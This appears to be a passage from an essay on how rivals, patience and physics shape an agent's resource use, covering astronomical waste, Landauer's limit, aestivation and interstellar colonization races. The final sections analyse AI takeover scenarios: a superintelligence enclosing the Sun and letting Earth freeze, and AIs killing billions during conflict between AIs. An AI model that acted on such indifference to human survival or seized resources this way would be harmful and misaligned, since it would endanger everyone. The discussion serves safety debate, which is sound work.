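If an agent has no competitors, perhaps because it has defeated them or because nobody else can do what it does, no one can take its customers or replace it with something better. The arguments of Alchian and Friedman then give no reason to expect it to be efficient, and any economizing has to come from its own goal.

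The economist John Hicks wrote in 1935 that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". Managers without competitors can relax because they want things besides profit. A paperclip maximizer has no other goals. Any energy it loses to friction is energy it can't turn into paperclips, whether or not it has competitors, so Omohundro's argument applies fully. But an agent whose goal is easy to meet, like the delivery robot with only 30 orders a day, may leave its brakes dragging for as long as it runs.

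Having no rivals also changes which methods are efficient. *Studies On Slack* describes a strategy game in which a player alone on a continent can accept being 10% weaker next turn to be twice as strong ten turns later, while players with hostile neighbors can't take the risk. An agent without rivals can begin projects that take decades to pay off. It needs no reserve against attack, although it still needs one against earthquakes and broken machines. If it is short of energy and in no hurry, it can save energy by running its chips more slowly.

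On the other hand, an agent with no rivals is less likely to have its mistakes corrected. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems as having two levels. A fast inner process, such as a company's planning department, makes the decisions but can be wrong about what works. A slow outer process, such as bankruptcy, eventually removes companies whose planners are badly wrong. Without rivals, the agent loses much of that outer check. If it wrongly believes that its way of refining oil is the best available, it has no competitor whose results could reveal the mistake.

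An AI could create some internal competition. Alexander's essay describes how Eddie Lampert, the head of the retailer Sears, split the company into departments that had to buy services from one another, which reportedly went very badly. An AI could avoid some of those problems by running several copies of itself with different methods, then replacing them all with copies of the best one. Those copies would be exact, so the AI would have the replication that companies lack.

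The trials would use resources, so the agent would try only changes that seemed likely to save or gain more than the trials used. It would also have to decide how to score the copies. If the score left out electricity, the agent could go on wasting it, because there would be no competitor making the same paperclips with less.

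## Long-horizon goals and physical limits on resources

An agent without rivals can begin projects that take decades to produce results. If its goal extends billions of years ahead, it can wait far longer, because a year is a tiny part of the time it has. An agent that looks idle or slow may therefore be using its resources well. How long it should wait depends on the risks it faces, whether it has rivals, and how much computation it can do per joule of energy.

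### What a year of delay costs

Suppose an agent runs on the light of a star that will shine steadily for another ten billion years, and values each year's light equally. If it starts a year late, it loses one ten-billionth of what it could have had. It should accept the delay if the extra year of preparation cuts its risk of complete failure by more than about one in ten billion.

In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this reasoning to humanity, calling the loss from delay "astronomical waste". He assumed that our local supercluster of galaxies contains $10^{13}$ stars, each able to power computers that perform $10^{42}$ operations per second. A human brain performs perhaps $10^{17}$ operations per second. Computers powered by these stars could then run $10^{38}$ human minds at once, so every century of delay loses about $10^{38}$ lives of a hundred years each. Even if each star supported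 only ten billion biological humans, more than ten trillion lives would be lost per second of delay.

Even given these numbers, Bostrom concluded that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should care much more about safety than about speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of a billion years is ten million years, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. The EA Forum's entry on astronomical waste compares a ten-year delay, which might lose a billionth of the future's value, with a 0.1% risk of extinction, which loses a thousandth of it on average, or a million times as much.

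Delay also puts some resources permanently out of reach, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away. Ord (2020) estimates in *The Precipice* that this loss is about one part in five billion per year. The figure comes from a model in *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021), in which the region we could ever reach has a radius of 16.7 billion light-years. Leaving a year later shrinks the radius by about one light-year. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the region loses about $3/(16.7 \times 10^9)$ of its volume, or one part in 5.6 billion.

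Within a single galaxy, delay could waste even less. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculate that a star like the Sun turns only about 0.07% of its mass into light over its lifetime. An agent that could convert the rest into energy would lose about one part in 15 trillion of the star's mass for each year the star shone unused.

Over a long horizon, lasting waste matters much more than delay. If friction takes 1% of an agent's energy for ten billion years, the agent loses as much as it would by starting 100 million years late. It can therefore spend a very long time looking for the fault and still come out ahead, which strengthens Omohundro's case for efficiency. But even billions of years help little with an intractable problem. Using the crude method described earlier, Drexler's hypothetical cube would need about 540 million years to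 plan 17 moves ahead and 57 billion years to plan 18.

### How impatience and rivals change the answer

Many agents care less about the future than the present. An agent that discounts at 1% a year values a benefit next year at 99% of the same benefit today. With a year's delay, it therefore loses 1% of everything it hopes to gain, 100 million times as much as the patient agent loses.

Suppose an agent is about to launch a project that has a 10% chance of failing completely, and each year of testing removes a tenth of the remaining risk. The table shows how long the agent should test.

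| Annual discount | Best number of years to test |
|---|---|
| None, with a ten-billion-year horizon | 175 |
| 0.1% | 22 |
| 1% | 1 |
| 3% | 0 |

At a discount of 1%, the first year of testing is worthwhile because it raises the chance of success from 90% to 91%, an improvement of 1.1%. The second year would raise it to 91.9%, an improvement of slightly less than 1%, so the agent should launch after the first year.

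The threat of a rival has the same effect as impatience. If there is a 1% chance each year that someone else will launch first and take everything, even a perfectly patient agent should launch after one year instead of 175, accepting a 9% risk of failure that it could have almost eliminated. In a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Christiano points out that going a couple of days faster gains a whole society almost nothing in the long run, but can win one competitor a much larger share.

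People who care mainly about those alive today also have a short horizon. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes their point of view and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In models that include discounting and progress in safety, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. This doesn't retract the 2003 argument. In the paper's forum version, Bostrom says the analysis leaves out the impersonal view, on which the main aim is to reduce the risk of extinction.

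### The energy needed to erase a bit

Risk aside, a patient agent may also have a reason to wait because the same energy might power more computation later. This idea depends on a limit that the physicist Rolf Landauer described in 1961.

Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1, and a computer resets it to 0. Before the reset the cell could be in either of two states, and afterwards it can be in only one. This lowers its entropy, a measure of how many arrangements a system might be in, by $k \ln 2$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, $1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total entropy to fall, so the entropy of something else has to rise by at least as much. If the computer passes the entropy to surroundings at temperature $T$, it has to give them at least this much heat:

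$$E = kT \ln 2.$$

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, erasing a bit takes at least $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of empty space today, the minimum is a hundredth of that. Drexler's cube would use $10^{-16}$ joules per operation. If each operation erased one bit, the cube would use about 35,000 times the minimum at room temperature.

Putting the computer in a refrigerator doesn't get around the limit. Erasing a bit at 3 kelvin produces only $2.9 \times 10^{-23}$ joules of heat, but a perfect refrigerator needs 99 times as much energy to pump that heat out into a room at 300 kelvin. The total equals the energy needed to erase the bit at room temperature.

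### Waiting for a colder universe

Radiation left over from the early universe fills space, and it cools steadily as the universe expands. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that advanced civilizations might gather resources and then go dormant until space is much colder. They call this aestivation, the word for an animal sleeping through a hot summer, and offer it as a possible reason why we haven't seen any aliens.

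They estimate that in about 1.4 trillion years, the temperature of the universe will approach a minimum of about $2.7 \times 10^{-30}$ kelvin, set by the universe's expansion. By Landauer's formula, a joule could then erase about $10^{30}$ times as many bits as it can now. The energy in the Earth's mass could then erase more bits than the energy of the whole observable universe could today.

Once the temperature reaches the floor, the civilization gains nothing by waiting longer, so it has a reason to wake up. It might wake earlier, after about 270 billion years, when the temperature reaches $10^{-8}$ kelvin. Below that temperature, errors in its memory would come mainly from quantum effects that further cooling doesn't reduce. By then, it could erase about 300 million times as many bits per joule as today.

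Even after waking, the civilization would do best to compute slowly, because its waste heat would warm it. In Sandberg and colleagues' model, its temperature rises with the fourth root of the power it uses. If it uses its energy 10,000 times more slowly, it runs at a tenth of the temperature and gets ten times as much computation from the same energy.

If a civilization sleeps for 1.4 trillion years to achieve a gain of $10^{30}$, a constant risk of about one in 20 billion per year of losing everything is enough to cancel the entire gain. A discount rate that high would cancel it too. Sandberg and colleagues argue that impatience needn't matter because a dormant civilization wouldn't experience the wait. But dormancy doesn't protect it from theft or accidents. They assume that the civilization has solved its internal conflicts and can hold its territory against others.

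### Why there may be nothing to wait for

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the physics behind the proposal. Landauer's formula gives the energy needed to transfer entropy to surroundings at a given temperature. Sandberg and colleagues assume that a civilization must transfer its entropy to the background radiation in space, but it could put the entropy somewhere else.

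If a trillion gas molecules are all in the left half of a box, an agent can in principle use them to erase bits without sending any heat into space. It swaps a random bit in a memory cell with the position of one molecule. The cell then definitely holds a 0, while the molecule is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The agent can do this a trillion times before the gas is completely mixed, whether it starts today or in a trillion years.

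Here the agent uses up negentropy, the difference between a system's entropy and the most it could have. Bennett and colleagues point out that today's universe is full of it. For example, an engine running on the temperature difference between a hot star and a cold planet can power memory erasure until the two are equally warm. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of memory, whatever the temperature of space.

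Waiting helps only once the agent has used up all such differences and everything it owns is at one temperature. Suppose its matter is at 300 kelvin and space is at 3. If it runs an engine on that difference now, and on each later difference as soon as it appears, it gets 94 units of erasure by Bennett and colleagues' formula. If it waits until space has cooled to 0.03 kelvin, it gets 9,990. Even then, instead of waiting, it could build insulated containers, trap some of the present radiation inside, and use that as a new place to put entropy. Bennett and colleagues conclude that a civilization has no reason to wait if it has not yet taken control of all the matter it can reach and fully used it.

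This objection is strong, and it extends beyond computation to a civilization that loses energy to friction when it moves matter around. It also gives an agent a reason to act early, because stars shining into empty space use up negentropy that the agent could have used. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out much of cosmology, and that it is unclear whether waiting would help even at the very end. But unless they are wrong about where entropy can go, an agent can't cite a gain of $10^{30}$ as a reason to leave its resources untouched today.

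### Why slow computing saves energy

Landauer's limit applies only when a computer erases information, which ordinary computers do constantly. For example, an AND gate outputs a 1 only if both of its input bits are 1s. If the output is 0, any of three inputs could have produced it, so the gate has erased information.

A reversible computer avoids this by keeping every intermediate result. It then copies out the answer and runs the computation backwards, which returns its memory to the starting state without erasing anything. In principle, it only has to use energy to prepare the blank memory that receives the answer.

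In practice, such a computer would still use energy in two other ways. Bennett and colleagues explain that pushing a computation forward at a finite speed creates something like friction, and that the loss per operation is inversely proportional to the time the operation takes. Errors also build up over time, and correcting them means erasing bits. If an operation takes time $t$, and $a$ and $b$ measure how bad the friction and the errors are, the loss per operation is

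$$\frac{a}{t} + bt.$$

This is smallest when $t = \sqrt{a/b}$. Suppose $a$ is 100 and $b$ is 1.

| Time per operation | Friction | Errors | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| 5 | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 101 |

An agent with plenty of time and limited energy should take 10 units of time per operation. Going slower would waste both time and energy. An agent racing a rival might take 5, doubling its speed for 25% more energy per operation, which is justified if the extra speed is worth that much. An agent short of hardware might also run faster, since each machine then does more work.

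### A race between two civilizations

If a rival can force an agent to hurry, agents that care only about speed might take over everything. The researcher Carl Shulman examined this worry with a thought experiment. Two neighboring civilizations start colonizing an empty universe at the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. Shulman asks how much of the universe the Locusts would get.

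The Eudaimonians can copy the Locusts' strategy and expand at nearly full speed to the most distant galaxies available, then turn to making people happy. Their probes have to carry instructions for this second stage, which adds a little mass. Shulman guesses that the extra mass might slow them by one part in a trillion. At that rate, they would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind the Locusts over ten billion light-years, much less than the random differences in the distances between stars.

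The expansion of the universe puts everything beyond the nearest several billion light-years out of reach, so the race ends before such a small handicap can matter. In an infinite universe full of reachable resources, the Locusts would eventually surround the Eudaimonians. The Eudaimonians are also unlikely to evolve into Locusts on the way, because probes can carry several copies of their instructions and compare them to correct errors.

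Estimates of the energy needed to colonize other galaxies support Shulman. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes a civilization that takes Mercury apart to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that this would take about 31 years. The civilization then uses the collected energy to launch 30-gram self-copying machines, with the rockets needed to slow them down, toward every galaxy they can reach. The launch times below allow for energy lost in the collectors and launchers.

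| Rocket for slowing down | Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

Speed matters because probes launched at 99% of light speed can reach more than five times as many galaxies as those launched at 80%. The Eudaimonians would have to match the Locusts' speed, but this would take only a few hours of the Sun's energy output. Going even faster brings little benefit, since launching a given mass at 99.9% of light speed takes 3.5 times as much energy as launching it at 99%, for less than 1% more speed. The instructions would also take up very little space. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a gram of diamond could in theory store about 20 times as much data as all of humanity held when they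 wrote.

None of this technology exists yet, and the low energy totals depend on the machine weighing only 30 grams. If it weighed 500 tons, as in an older and more cautious design, the launches would use between 750 and 11,400 years of the Sun's output. Even 11,400 years is only about a millionth of ten billion years, so a civilization could complete the launches and still have nearly all its star's energy left.

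The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is less confident. His 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* discusses what Christiano called the "strategy-stealing assumption", which is that an agent with good values can do whatever its competitors do and then use the proceeds differently. This works well against a paperclip maximizer. Both sides want resources left at the end of the race, so both would gain from agreeing not to use them all up for speed.

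It works less well against Locusts, because they want resources only for spreading. They will burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, and they have no reason to agree to stop. The Eudaimonians, who want to fill the galaxy with happy people, can match them only by burning the resources those people would need. Shulman answers that such sacrifices make sense mainly early on, when each gain in speed may win many more galaxies. Near the end, little is left to win, so the Eudaimonians can keep the last galaxies they reach. Carlsmith says that the outcome depends on the physics of colonization and doesn't claim to be an expert on it.

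The Locusts could also attack. Shulman's argument is about a race for unclaimed galaxies, and it doesn't show that the winner can keep them. If attacking is easier than defending, the Eudaimonians might have to spend most of their energy on weapons indefinitely. Carlsmith is surprised by how many people feel sure that war in space would favor the defender. One reader of the talk puts the chance that it would at about 80%, and so expects unrestrained competition with Locusts to lose about 20% of the future's value.

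Burning a galaxy to gain a little speed is usually wasteful for the Eudaimonians, but it is the most efficient choice for the Locusts, even though it leaves nothing behind.

### Would a maximizer leave Earth its sunlight?

Suppose a superintelligence surrounds the Sun with collectors, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, but for its own purposes. If it blocks all the light, people on Earth will freeze. It could save them by leaving a small gap. Some people expect it to leave the gap, or to leave Earth alone altogether, because the Solar System has so much energy that giving up our share would make little difference to it.

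Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), argues that a superintelligence collecting the Sun's energy wouldn't leave a gap for Earth's sunlight just because the loss would be tiny. Earth receives about $4.5 \times 10^{-10}$ of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares leaving the gap to asking Bernard Arnault, who had about 170 billion dollars, for 77 dollars, which is about the same fraction of his wealth. Arnault could spare the money without noticing, but he would give it to a stranger only if he wanted to. An AI that cares only about paperclips could make very slightly more of them by closing the gap, so it would close it.

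Humans may not be able to secure sunlight by working for the AI, because it may be able to produce more with Earth's sunlight than they can offer in return. Similarly, it wasn't profitable to keep feeding every horse once there were cars. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but Yudkowsky replies that this assumes both countries go on existing.

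An AI that needed only a few gigawatts would leave the rest of the sunlight unused. Yudkowsky doubts that developers would stop at such an AI, because one that works harder on difficult problems earns them more money. An easygoing AI might also build a more ambitious one to do its work. Both are reasons to expect somebody to build an AI with an open-ended goal, but neither shows that such an AI would place no value on people.

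Christiano disagrees about what a small sacrifice implies. In the comment on Soares's post, Christiano guesses that sparing humanity would use between a billionth and a trillionth of an AI's resources. Most of this would come from delaying development, perhaps by a month, to keep Earth livable. A month is about one part in 120 billion of ten billion years, which falls within that range. Because the sacrifice is so small, even a very slight preference for or against human survival would probably determine whether the AI spares humanity.

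Two quantities determine what the AI does. Let $c$ be the fraction of its resources that it gives up by sparing people. Let $w$ be how much its goal values their survival, as a fraction of the value of everything it could do with all its resources. If the value of resources rises in proportion to their amount, the AI spares people when

$$w > c.$$

If $w$ is one in a billion, the AI leaves a gap in its collectors, because the gap lets through only about half a billionth of the Sun's output. If $w$ is one in a trillion, it closes the gap, but it might still keep people alive in some other way, since eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, roughly two parts in $10^{15}$ of the Sun's output. If $w$ is zero and people are of no use to the AI, it won't give up any resources for them.

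The sacrifice might also be larger than Yudkowsky's figure. *On eating the sun*, a 2025 forum post, points out that the Sun contains most of the mass for light-years around, and that an AI could use the mass itself for computing. Keeping the Sun intact would then mean giving up far more than the sunlight that reaches Earth. But the AI could dismantle the Sun and light the Earth with lamps. If it could turn mass entirely into energy, matching the sunlight Earth gets now would take about 60,000 metric tons of matter a year, or about three parts in ten trillion of the Sun's mass over ten billion years.

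We can therefore use a good estimate of $c$ to work out how much an AI would have to care, but not whether it would. Christiano thinks a little concern is quite likely, because an AI's preferences may be as messy as ours. A trillionth of humanity's income is about 100 dollars a year, and we spend much more than that on protecting nature and honoring gods that many people don't believe in. An AI might also spare people in case other powerful beings would reward it for doing so.

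Soares replies that the post is about an AI that is completely indifferent to people. He accepts that an AI might well care slightly about something like humans, but says it might satisfy that concern by replacing us with something it likes better. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that an AI that acts nice 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice, and that most slightly human-like preferences wouldn't give people a slightly nice future. In the formula, a preference counts toward $w$ only if keeping actual people alive is the best way to satisfy it.

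Christiano's argument doesn't make people safe either. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, and thought the most likely reason was conflict between powerful AIs. An AI fighting a rival can't treat a month's delay as a tiny part of ten billion years. If sparing people lowered its chance of winning by one in a million, and losing meant losing everything, $c$ would be at least a millionth. An AI that valued people at a billionth of its resources would spare them in peacetime but let them die during such a conflict.
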